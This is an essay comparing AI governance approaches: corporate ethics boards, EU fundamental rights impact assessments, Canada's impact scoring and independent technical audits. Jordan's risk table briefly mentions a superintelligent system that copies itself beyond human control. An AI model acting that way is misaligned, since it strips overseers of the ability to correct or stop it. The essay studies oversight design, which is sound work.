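How much a board can do depends on how much time its members have. Axon's board met officially twice a year, and the company paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. People working on those terms can comment on strategy, but they can't check every release of a large software company. Full-time members could check far more, but they would depend more on the company's money, so how it funds them would matter more. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance.

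The features that make an ethics board effective are often the ones companies least want. *SCOR* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025), a proposed framework for groups of organisations that work together on AI, calls for boards with genuine veto power and sets a target of an ethics review for every high-risk project before deployment. It offers no pilot data, and a company could meet the target by classifying fewer projects as high-risk.

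### A company board on the medical model

Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who runs an ethics consultancy, made the simpler proposal in the *Harvard Business Review* in April 2021 that a company using AI needs an institutional review board. *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*, published later that month by the engineers' association IEEE, describes how this would work. The board would include engineers, product designers, lawyers, security officers and ethicists. Specialists would join for particular products, such as a doctor for a hospital tool, and at least one member would have no tie to the company. Teams would consult the board as early as possible, preferably before research or product development begins, when changes are cheap.

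The company would have to decide whether the board's refusal is final or open to appeal. IEEE advises that a board with more authority is likely to reduce risk more. If a company copied the medical model in full, even its chief executive could not launch a product the board had refused. That is a lot to expect of a company that, unlike many of the Chinese developers in the previous section, has no legal duty to set up a board.

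Blackman's board would reason from its earlier decisions, like the expert boards that Llopis and colleagues propose. Companies can easily adopt a value such as fairness and then stretch it when a project is profitable. If the board had refused a contract with one country because of how its government operates, members would apply the same reasoning to the next such contract. For a case without precedent, they could invent a similar one and work out what their principles require. This should make decisions more consistent, but the precedents would normally stay inside the company, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had changed its reasoning for a more valuable customer.

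Some organisations already have algorithm review boards, which are similar to ethics boards. *Investigating algorithm review boards for organizational responsible artificial intelligence governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 technical contributors at various organisations. The study confirmed that these boards exist in finance and found extensive use in health. Organisations combined them with other forms of AI governance, and the findings suggested that ordinary institutional review boards are not enough to govern algorithms. A study of 17 interviews can show that algorithm review boards exist and what they cover, but not how common they are or how well they work.

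The American Association for Physician Leadership's *The Ethics of Managing People's Data* supports most of Blackman's main points and suggests a smaller group of four to seven people. It also recommends reserving the full board for harder cases, as the London School of Economics does with its most complicated projects.

### A committee with tiers of review

Jordan's 2019 design for an AI research committee, which the think tank Future of Privacy Forum published, is largely about deciding which projects need that much attention. Jordan borrows four risk groups from biosafety, where committees sort organisms and toxins by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can prevent or treat it. Group 1 contains harmless software, such as a game that adjusts to its player. Group 4 contains systems that could do irreparable damage and for which countermeasures are a distant prospect, such as a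 superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control. The group and the planned activity together determine the level of review:

| Review needed | Example |
|---|---|
| None | A teaching demonstration on a system without a network connection |
| Notice to the committee before work starts | Reverse engineering an existing system in a laboratory when the outcome is uncertain |
| Approval by the committee before work starts | An early test of an autonomous consumer product, with no people or animals involved |
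| Approval by the committee and by the board for human or animal research, with federal advice | A pilot study with healthy volunteers in a controlled setting |
| Review by the committee, with federal advice on matters such as containment | A study of a new computer vision system in ordinary driving |
| Review by the committee and a federal body | Deployment of a system that people can't correct, or that lacks several independent ways to shut it down |

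The last row ties ethical review to human oversight. If people can't reliably stop a system, the local committee may not settle the matter alone.

The committee would have at least seven members, including experts in AI design and programming and someone from the community with no tie to the institution. As AI becomes more capable, one member would speak for the AI systems, much as vets speak for animals on animal research committees. Jordan also wants a public register of projects, modelled on clinical trial registers, which would disclose some of what a company board keeps private. Drug companies already register their trials publicly, which weakens the objection companies may raise that a register would expose trade secrets.

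The risk groups are less convincing than the tiers. Group 2 includes both autocorrect that weakens people's spelling and diagnostic software that weakens doctors' ability to diagnose without it, although a missed cancer is far worse than a misspelt word. Software that ranks job applicants or defendants does not clearly fit any group, because the groups are based mainly on dependence and loss of control. Jordan also limits the committee to narrow questions about the risk and type of harm in a project, so it would struggle to reject a fairly safe product that nobody needs. Jordan does acknowledge that existing review boards have had rigid procedures, caused costly delays and been captured by powerful interests.

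### How Microsoft and SAP review cases now

Microsoft also sorts its projects before reviewing them. Employees answer a small set of factual questions about a generative AI product, and an automated process directs them to the requirements that fit its risk. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, nearly 2,500 such cases went through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026. A case also needs a "Sensitive Use" review if foreseeable use or misuse could:

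- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to health care might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, for example through cameras in public spaces that affect freedom of assembly.

The Sensitive Uses team works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. It handled more than 450 cases in the same twelve months and has handled more than 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved either AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, or similar autonomy in office work. Nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers. Microsoft also has a list of restricted uses, and it can't deploy another company's AI application for any of them.

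A Responsible AI Council of senior executives, led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer, meets quarterly to oversee the programme. Responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the company's directors.

Copilot Health, a service that answers questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices, shows what early review can add. Reviewers and developers realised that users might leave out the most important fact, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The developers therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent. Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026. The change is useful, but Microsoft chose the example, and the product went ahead. The company reports how many sensitive cases the team handled, but not how many it refused.

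SAP, the German business software company, gives a committee the final decision. Lombana Diaz and Welsch (2023) say in the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook*, updated in May 2026, that every AI use case must complete an impact assessment at the start of development. According to SAP's training material, a steering committee then approves high-risk cases, a panel of outside experts gives independent feedback, and an AI Ethics Office coordinates the work. Reviewers can escalate a case or stop it. The outside experts are more independent than employees would be, but they only advise.

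The definition of high risk determines how much work reaches the committee. In an earlier account of the procedure, SAP listed five criteria and treated a use case as high-risk if it met any one of them, such as processing personal data. Because SAP's software handles payrolls and staff records, that criterion alone could cover a very large share of its products. The ethics office checked each classification before the committee began its review, which presumably removed some mistakes, but a committee with such a broad remit may have little time for the cases that worry it most.

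SAP also lets people raise concerns later. Employees take doubts to their own management first and then, if questions remain, to the AI Ethics Office. This process works badly for an engineer whose manager is the source of the problem. Users and other affected people, inside or outside the company, can report concerns anonymously through an online tool.

### What a board can require of human oversight

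Supporters of company ethics boards think the people who oversee AI systems are asked to settle questions they lack the training or authority to answer. They want boards to handle those questions, not to replace the overseers. In SAP's *Giving AI a moral compass*, Blackman says data scientists have no training in ethical impact and can't "math their way out" of such problems. He gives the example of software that scans employees' outgoing email and flags aggressive messages. Someone in human resources still has to read each flagged message and decide whether the context justifies action, but the board should decide whether to scan everyone's email at all.

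If the board approves the software, it can specify which decisions must stay with a person. It could follow Microsoft's example. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent can send emails and manage calendars, but it needs the user's explicit approval before sending or changing anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. When Microsoft deploys outside AI applications, its rules call for trained staff and a way to override or halt the system.

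SAP's earlier policy was more flexible. EPI-USE Labs' *SAP's AI ethics* explains that the choice between a human in the loop, on the loop or in command depended on the use, the state of the art and the risk to people's rights. This flexibility suits a company with many products, but a team in a hurry may choose whatever slows it down least, so the board should approve the choice. Lombana Diaz and Welsch cite an assessment of 2,972 companies in which only 12.4% had any policy to ensure human oversight.

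The board also has to say when a case should come back to it. For a hiring tool, the board might let the software sort applications but require a recruiter to make every rejection. The company would have to return to the board if rejection rates rose sharply for one group, or if managers wanted to use the tool for promotions. Staff need a clear way to raise such cases. Blackman describes one company with an "ethical champion" who can take difficult questions to a committee.

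More recently, Blackman has put greater weight on the people closest to the work. In *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down*, a podcast summary from People Managing People, he argues that older forms of governance can't keep up with generative AI and agents. *Why Is AI Governance Broken and What Replaces It*, an account of his views by the marketing firm The Pedowitz Group, describes teams of a data scientist, a risk professional and the manager who owns the business process. The data scientist can reduce false outputs, and the manager knows where a person needs to step in. These teams could act faster than a central board. But the manager also wants the product to work, so someone outside the team still has to limit what the team may approve.

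A developer's board has less influence once the product is sold. Under SAP's *Global AI Ethics Policy*, whose third version took effect on 15 June 2026, customers are solely responsible for using AI systems lawfully and for their intended purpose. SAP's reviewers can insist on a control that lets a recruiter reject the software's ranking, but the customer decides how many applications that recruiter must review in a day.

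## The view that rights law and impact assessments should carry the weight

A company that sets up its own ethics board usually chooses the principles the board applies and can reinterpret them when a large contract is at stake. Many European lawyers and civil society groups prefer to start from fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, because the company did not write them and cannot change them. They want an organisation to assess which rights a system could harm before using it, record its reasoning, and face an authority or a court if the assessment is wrong.

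### Why rights instead of principles

In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, the law professor Alessandro Mantelero (2024) argues that ethical principles are too vague to serve as the standard for review. Two reviewers can endorse "fairness" and still disagree about whether a bank may use postcodes to score loan applicants. Discrimination law narrows the disagreement because it names the characteristics it protects, and courts have spent decades deciding when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group and which reasons can justify the rule.

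EU law has a settled test for limits on privacy and most other rights. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a measure that restricts a right must have a basis in law and leave the core of the right intact. It must also be proportionate, which includes serving a legitimate aim and being necessary to achieve it. An employment office that could help the same people with less data fails this test, even if its aim is legitimate.

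Courts can also enforce rights against a whole system. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, software that Dutch authorities used to combine government records and flag people for possible benefit and tax fraud. The judges held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. They declared the law to have no binding effect. A caseworker who dismissed a false flag would have corrected only that case. But the law had been in force for about six years by the time of the ruling. Impact assessments are meant to apply the same reasoning before anyone is flagged.

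### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). The requirement covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, if they plan to use a system from the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as water supply, are exempt. Banks and insurers must also carry out an assessment if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

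Article 27 leaves a large gap. Hiring software is high-risk under Annex III, but a private employer that uses it to rank applicants doesn't have to assess its effect on their rights unless the employer provides a public service. Article 27 also excludes systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The assessment has six elements. An employment office that wanted to profile job seekers would have to set out:

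- the process in which it will use the system, such as deciding who gets a training place, in line with the provider's intended purpose;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected, for example older workers or single parents;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of what the provider has disclosed;
- how it will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions;
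- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure.

The fifth element turns the oversight measures of Article 14 into a local plan. A useful plan would include how many cases an adviser handles in a day and whether an override needs a manager's signature. But Article 27 requires only a description, so an office could probably comply by naming the adviser's role and the training course.

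The duty applies to the first use of a system. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer may in similar cases rely on earlier assessments, including the provider's, and must update the information if it considers that something has changed. After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and submits the completed template. Deployers may be exempt from notifying if an authority has allowed urgent use of a system for exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for a reply, so an EU deployer can go ahead once it has assessed and notified, whereas China's ethics committees can refuse a project.

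The six elements also do not require the office to show that profiling is necessary, or that it has considered another way of helping people find work. Necessity was the question that decided the SyRI case.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In 2026, before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules had started to apply, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Article 27 remained in the Act, despite what EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) describes as industry pressure to remove or replace it. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, signed the paper with eight other groups, including Amnesty International.

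The starting date for Annex III systems, and so for Article 27, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. EDRi points out that systems on the market before then may avoid the full high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them, and that public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their existing systems into line. A profiling tool that an employment office buys in 2027 could therefore run for almost three years before it has to comply. EDRi also expects the delay to encourage providers to launch early.

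The Omnibus also changed how the assessment relates to the older data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Under the original wording, which the German consultancy DATUREX reprints, the new assessment was to complement the older one where the two overlapped. Deployers may now refer to the data protection assessment or quote from it, provided that it meets the requirements of Article 27 of the AI Act.

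EDRi accepts that relying on an existing data protection assessment can save pointless repetition, but worries that some deployers will cite the old document and do nothing more. A data protection assessment should in theory consider every right, but most organisations concentrate on data security. Some harms also have little to do with personal data. For example, an office that replaces its counter staff with software can make it harder to get help, even if it handles every record properly.

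Data protection can easily dominate a template that combines both assessments, as DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, shows. Of its 64 pages, 40 cover data protection and the last five cover fundamental rights. The page count somewhat understates the rights part, since assessors have to fill in its tables separately for each right. The GDPR also requires a data protection assessment to address necessity and proportionality, which Article 27 leaves out. The Catalan template includes an early question about whether less intrusive methods could produce the same results. A deployer that reused that part of its data protection assessment would produce a better rights assessment than Article 27 demands.

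### The Commission's draft template

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, published a draft questionnaire for these assessments on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the order of Article 27's six elements and comes with a notice explaining who must carry out an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to the draft. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final template, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online form.

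Civil society groups had said what they wanted before the draft came out. In June 2026, EDRi was counting on the template to clarify what a deployer may take from a data protection assessment. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation in the assessments. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist and divides it into five phases instead.

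A template can't fix most of this. The AI Office has no power to extend the duty to private employers, and a questionnaire that keeps to the six elements is unlikely to make an office justify profiling in the first place. A template can make assessments easier to compare, which will matter to an authority that receives thousands of them. Mantelero sees a more basic limit, which is that questionnaires help people plan an assessment and spot risks but don't measure those risks. An office might correctly write that older workers could lose access to training without knowing whether this is a minor problem or a reason to stop.

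### Rating each right separately

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a way to rate the risks. The Commission's research ethics team published this guidance note in May for researchers applying for EU funding, mainly from Horizon Europe, and for the experts reviewing their proposals. The note is advice, not official EU guidance, and it is slightly out of date because its web sources date from early 2024 and it doesn't mention the Omnibus.

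Horizon Europe already has an ethics review, which traditionally doesn't focus on fundamental rights. Mantelero adds a rights assessment to it and keeps both, because they cover different aspects of whether a project is acceptable. The ethics part covers whether the system fits the values of the groups in which it will be used, while the rights part covers whether it respects what affected individuals are entitled to. With a companion robot for schools, for example, reviewers would consider which values the robot conveys to children and the children's rights to education and freedom of thought. The note includes one questionnaire for researchers and another for reviewers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that reviewers should ask for a rights assessment if a proposal lacks one.

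Researchers rate every affected right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating combines four judgements, and the Catalan template arranges the same four in a series of tables:

1. **Likelihood** combines the probability of harm with exposure, meaning how many people the harm could reach.
2. **Severity** combines the gravity of the harm with the effort people would need to overcome or reverse it.
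3. **Overall impact** on that right combines likelihood and severity.

The assessor then chooses measures to reduce the impact and rates the impact that remains. Suppose a bank is considering a credit-scoring system trained on its past loans. For non-discrimination, the probability of harm may be high because the bank used to turn down many applicants from one minority. The gravity is high because applicants who are refused can't buy a home, and the effort of putting it right is high because they don't know why they were refused. For data protection, the rating may be low because the bank keeps its records securely and uses only the data it needs.

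If the bank numbered the levels from one to four and took an average, a very high risk of discrimination and a low risk to data protection would come out at 2.5, between medium and high. This would hide the problem the bank most needs to deal with and imply that good data security makes up for discrimination, which no court would accept. The numbers would also be unfounded, because nobody has shown that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from high to very high. Mantelero therefore uses no numerical scores and never averages across rights. If protecting one right means restricting another, the assessor has to justify this openly, much as a judge would.

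The method still combines scores somewhat awkwardly within each right. A harm that could ruin a few people scores low on exposure, which may lower the likelihood and then the overall rating. This fits badly with the idea that every individual holds these rights. An assessor can partly correct for this by rating a vulnerable group separately, but must first notice that the group exists.

Some organisations are already building tools of this kind. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released free desktop software in October 2026 that rates four indicators for each affected right. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, combine a questionnaire with a matrix and try the method on a case called LoanLens. Seven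 of the ten authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, so they know how banks lend, but they are also designing an assessment that their employer may have to undergo.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA. It covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 to support the Council's treaty on AI, but its use is voluntary. Assessors first study the system and its setting, then involve the people it may affect, rate the risks, and plan how to reduce them. The first stage includes an initial judgement on whether AI is an appropriate solution at all. Article 27 includes neither that judgement nor a stage for involving affected people.

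### Canada's score

Canada's federal government does what Mantelero advises against and adds everything up. Departments that automate administrative decisions must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The page for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to at most 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, and the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making attaches requirements to each level:

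| Level | Share of maximum score | Impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A person must make the final decision |

Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on a disability benefit, and its risk answers add up to 90 out of a maximum of 169. That is 53%, which puts the system at Level III, so an official must make each final decision. The score is reduced by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6. With 61 points its score stays at 90, but with 62 it falls to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum. The system is then at Level II and may refuse the benefit without an official looking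 at the case. The reduction moves any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

Defenders of the discount can reply that mitigation makes a system safer and that departments need a reason to invest in it. But the mitigation questions cover matters such as consultations, audit trails and privacy safeguards. An audit trail helps an applicant prove a mistake months later, but it is a poor substitute for an official who might have noticed the mistake before the payments stopped.

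The weights can also dilute a serious harm within the total, as Mantelero warns. Questions about the system's impact, which cover rights, equality, dignity, health and income, contribute up to 52 points, while questions about its data contribute up to 55. A system with the worst possible impact score and no points elsewhere would be at 31%, or Level II, though no real system would score like that. Departments that don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a system look safer when the question is about risk.

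The Canadian approach has one clear advantage over Article 27. An EU deployer describes its own plan for human oversight, and a thin plan may pass, whereas a Canadian department at Level III must have a person make the final decision. The department must also complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into operation, so that the final result describes the system as built.

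### When organisations assess themselves

Critics object that in both places the organisation that wants the system also judges it. An EU deployer decides which groups to consider, how to describe the risks and whether anything has changed enough to need an update. Even an honest deployer may do this badly. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on interviews with people in the field and found that many of them do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights.

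Canada requires outside peer review for projects at Levels II, III and IV, and departments must publish their assessments (Government of Canada, 2025). In a published assessment, the federal immigration department scored one of its systems at 52, which was Level II under the rules of the time (IRCC, 2023). It therefore had to consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a plain-language summary. A system for sorting a benefits workload scored 30 in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which put it at Level I, so it needed no peer review. But the department's own answers determine the level, so a department that underestimates the risk can also avoid the reviewer who might have noticed the mistake.

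Publishing impact assessments helps people outside government. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the World Privacy Forum (2024) interviewed an immigration and refugee lawyer for its study of how Canada's tool has evolved. He reads the published assessments to find out how algorithms affect his clients' cases. He can learn only a limited amount from them, and the immigration department noted in its 2023 assessment that it might keep the assessed system's rules secret to protect the immigration system's integrity.

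The EU relies more on its authorities. Under Article 27, deployers must send them each completed template but don't have to publish anything. FRA (2025) recommends that governments give oversight bodies enough funding, staff and technical support. Without these, an authority might leave the templates unread until someone complains.

### Lawful uses that are still wrong

The other objection is that a system can respect every right and still be a bad idea. Suppose insurers use AI to price life cover by neighbourhood, with accurate data and no unlawful discrimination. If every insurer does this, people in unhealthy towns may no longer be able to afford cover. Rights law gives little guidance on whether insurance should spread such risks or charge people for them, and each insurer's assessment would describe only its own small part of the problem.

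Supporters of the rights approach reply that people call a system lawful too quickly. A statute authorized SyRI, but a court later questioned whether that statute was proportionate, and a serious assessment might have raised the same doubts years earlier. Many complaints that sound purely ethical, such as that an employer watches its staff too closely, turn out to be about necessity and proportionality.

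That reply doesn't help the people in the unhealthy towns. For cases like theirs, Mantelero's note keeps an ethics assessment alongside the rights assessment, with a panel of reviewers who can query both. This arrangement covers researchers who want EU funding, whereas an insurer has to complete only the rights assessment before it can start charging the new prices.

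## The view that independent technical audit should come first

Supporters of technical audit want auditors, preferably from outside the company, to measure what a system does before boards and regulators discuss whether it is acceptable. They think reviewers who lack these measurements are guessing. For example, a bank could rate its credit-scoring system's risk of discrimination as "medium" in a rights assessment without running the system on any loan applications.

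Facial recognition is their best-known example. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial systems for years without comparing error rates between demographic groups. Then an outside audit called Gender Shades found that facial analysis software worked much less well on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The institute had overlooked a similar problem in the systems it was testing, some of which were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. No committee could have worked out that figure by discussing fairness, and the institute's own experts, who could have found it, hadn't looked.

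### From inside auditors to outside ones

Before leading that paper, Inioluwa Deborah Raji worked on audits by a company's own staff. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued that outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when a product may already have hurt people, and can see only its outputs. Employees can examine the training data and early versions while there is still time to drop the project. But the researchers also conceded that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

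By 2022 Raji put much more weight on outside auditors. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of internal researchers who had criticised large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal auditors also tend to look at whatever is easiest to measure, and they listen most to customers. For example, a company that sells software to the police will ask officers what they need, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may want something different.

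Outside auditors have trouble getting access to systems, however. Researchers at New York University who studied Facebook's advertising algorithm received a cease-and-desist letter. Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would show auditors where to look, and a board to oversee the auditors. They would also stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, since a two-year trial with environmental auditors found that those paid from a common fund were more accurate.

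The newest proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. When a developer does give outsiders more access, it can heavily influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the model's internals, read governance records and interview staff. The audits they propose would cover the whole company, including models that only its employees use, because a model can cause harm without being released.

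Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would presumably gain from demand for audits. The group does ask for independent checks on audit quality, and for legal protection for auditors who act in good faith.

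### How an audit works

An audit needs precise criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues suggest, for example, that an auditor checking an advertising platform for bias should ask whether it violates a particular part of the US Fair Housing Act. The auditor then needs access to the system, which may range from querying the finished product to reading its code. After testing the system, the auditor reports the findings, and someone follows up to make sure the problems are fixed.

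The 2020 framework for internal audits goes through these steps with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the booth is for and whom it could affect. An ethics review board with varied members examines the project.
2. **Mapping.** They identify who is building it and list possible failures. The booth may not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a straight face.
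3. **Collecting documents.** Records of the training data show that 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** The auditors choose pictures that are likely to confuse the software. They rate each failure by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** Auditors and engineers agree on remedies, such as training on more varied faces and asking customers for permission before the automatic shutter is switched on.

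The same procedure might lead the auditors to recommend cancelling a second imaginary product, which screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

In Raji and colleagues' framework, ethical review comes before testing, which is a difficulty for the view that measurement should come first. Auditors don't know to test a smile-triggered photo booth on people who rarely smile until somebody has thought about who might want a photograph. Engineers will also ask how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and Raji and colleagues had no established threshold to give them.

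### Auditing the model, the organisation and the effects

People use the word "audit" for at least three kinds of work, which can reach different conclusions about the same product. Here is how each might apply to software that ranks job applicants:

| Audit of | What the auditor does | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Runs past applications through the software and compares the scores of different groups | How recruiters use the scores |
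| The organisation's process | Reads records and interviews staff about how they chose the training data and who approved the release | Whether the software treats applicants fairly |
| The system's effects | Compares who gets interviews and jobs before and after the employer adopts the software | Which part of the hiring process caused a change |

Auditors can examine a model before anyone relies on it. They usually have to wait until it is in use to audit its effects, but that audit can include how people oversee the system. If recruiters accept every low score without reading the application, a test of the model won't reveal it, even if the model appears fair.

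### Ethics-based auditing at AstraZeneca

Some researchers have tried to combine audit and ethics by auditing against moral principles. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, describe ethics-based auditing as a structured assessment of whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with such principles. They spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca, which published its principles for data and AI in November 2020 and a year later hired an outside firm to audit it.

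The auditors looked at how the company governed AI and examined selected projects in depth. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, even though it included no technical tests of individual models. One employee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Deciding what to audit was hard. One manager insisted that his team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical methods. AstraZeneca dealt with such disputes by listing examples of what its rules covered, which included an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial but not a routine statistical test. This was practical, but it didn't produce a complete inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to help choose projects to examine.

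Suppliers were another problem. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee admitted that the outside partner holding the data had not shared it. Mökander and Floridi warn that if purchased systems face weaker requirements than those built in-house, a company may outsource its most sensitive projects.

The audit seems to have been useful mainly because it prompted people to think. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. Managers who knew the audit was coming talked to their teams about the principles. But Mökander and Floridi studied how AstraZeneca carried out the audit, not whether its AI systems improved. They acknowledge that this kind of audit can check a company's quality management but can't verify how a system affects people over time. They also disclose that AstraZeneca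 funded Mökander's doctorate.

The AstraZeneca audit covered ethics but left out the measurements. It also assessed the company against principles the company had written itself, a weakness that led Mantelero and others to prefer fundamental rights as the standard.

### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tools. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

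The auditor compares groups by sex, race and combinations of the two. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

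For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this ignores the rest of the distribution. If an employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, two groups could have equal shares above the median while one of them gets almost no interviews. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, one of the firms that conduct these audits, so they have no obvious interest in criticizing the audits.

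The law also leaves a lot to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law doesn't settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, or whether they should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A conscientious auditor can do more than the law requires, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits for this law that also cover the company's governance and risk assessment.

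### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to act as job seekers and search employers' websites for audits in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted audits and 13 that had posted notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses.

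The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

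The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, explains that employers can avoid the duty by making sure human managers play the predominant role in decisions. This creates the problem Green warned about, because having a human decision-maker protects the software from scrutiny. A manager could follow the ranking nearly every time, and a job seeker would have no way of knowing.

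Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, since a low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

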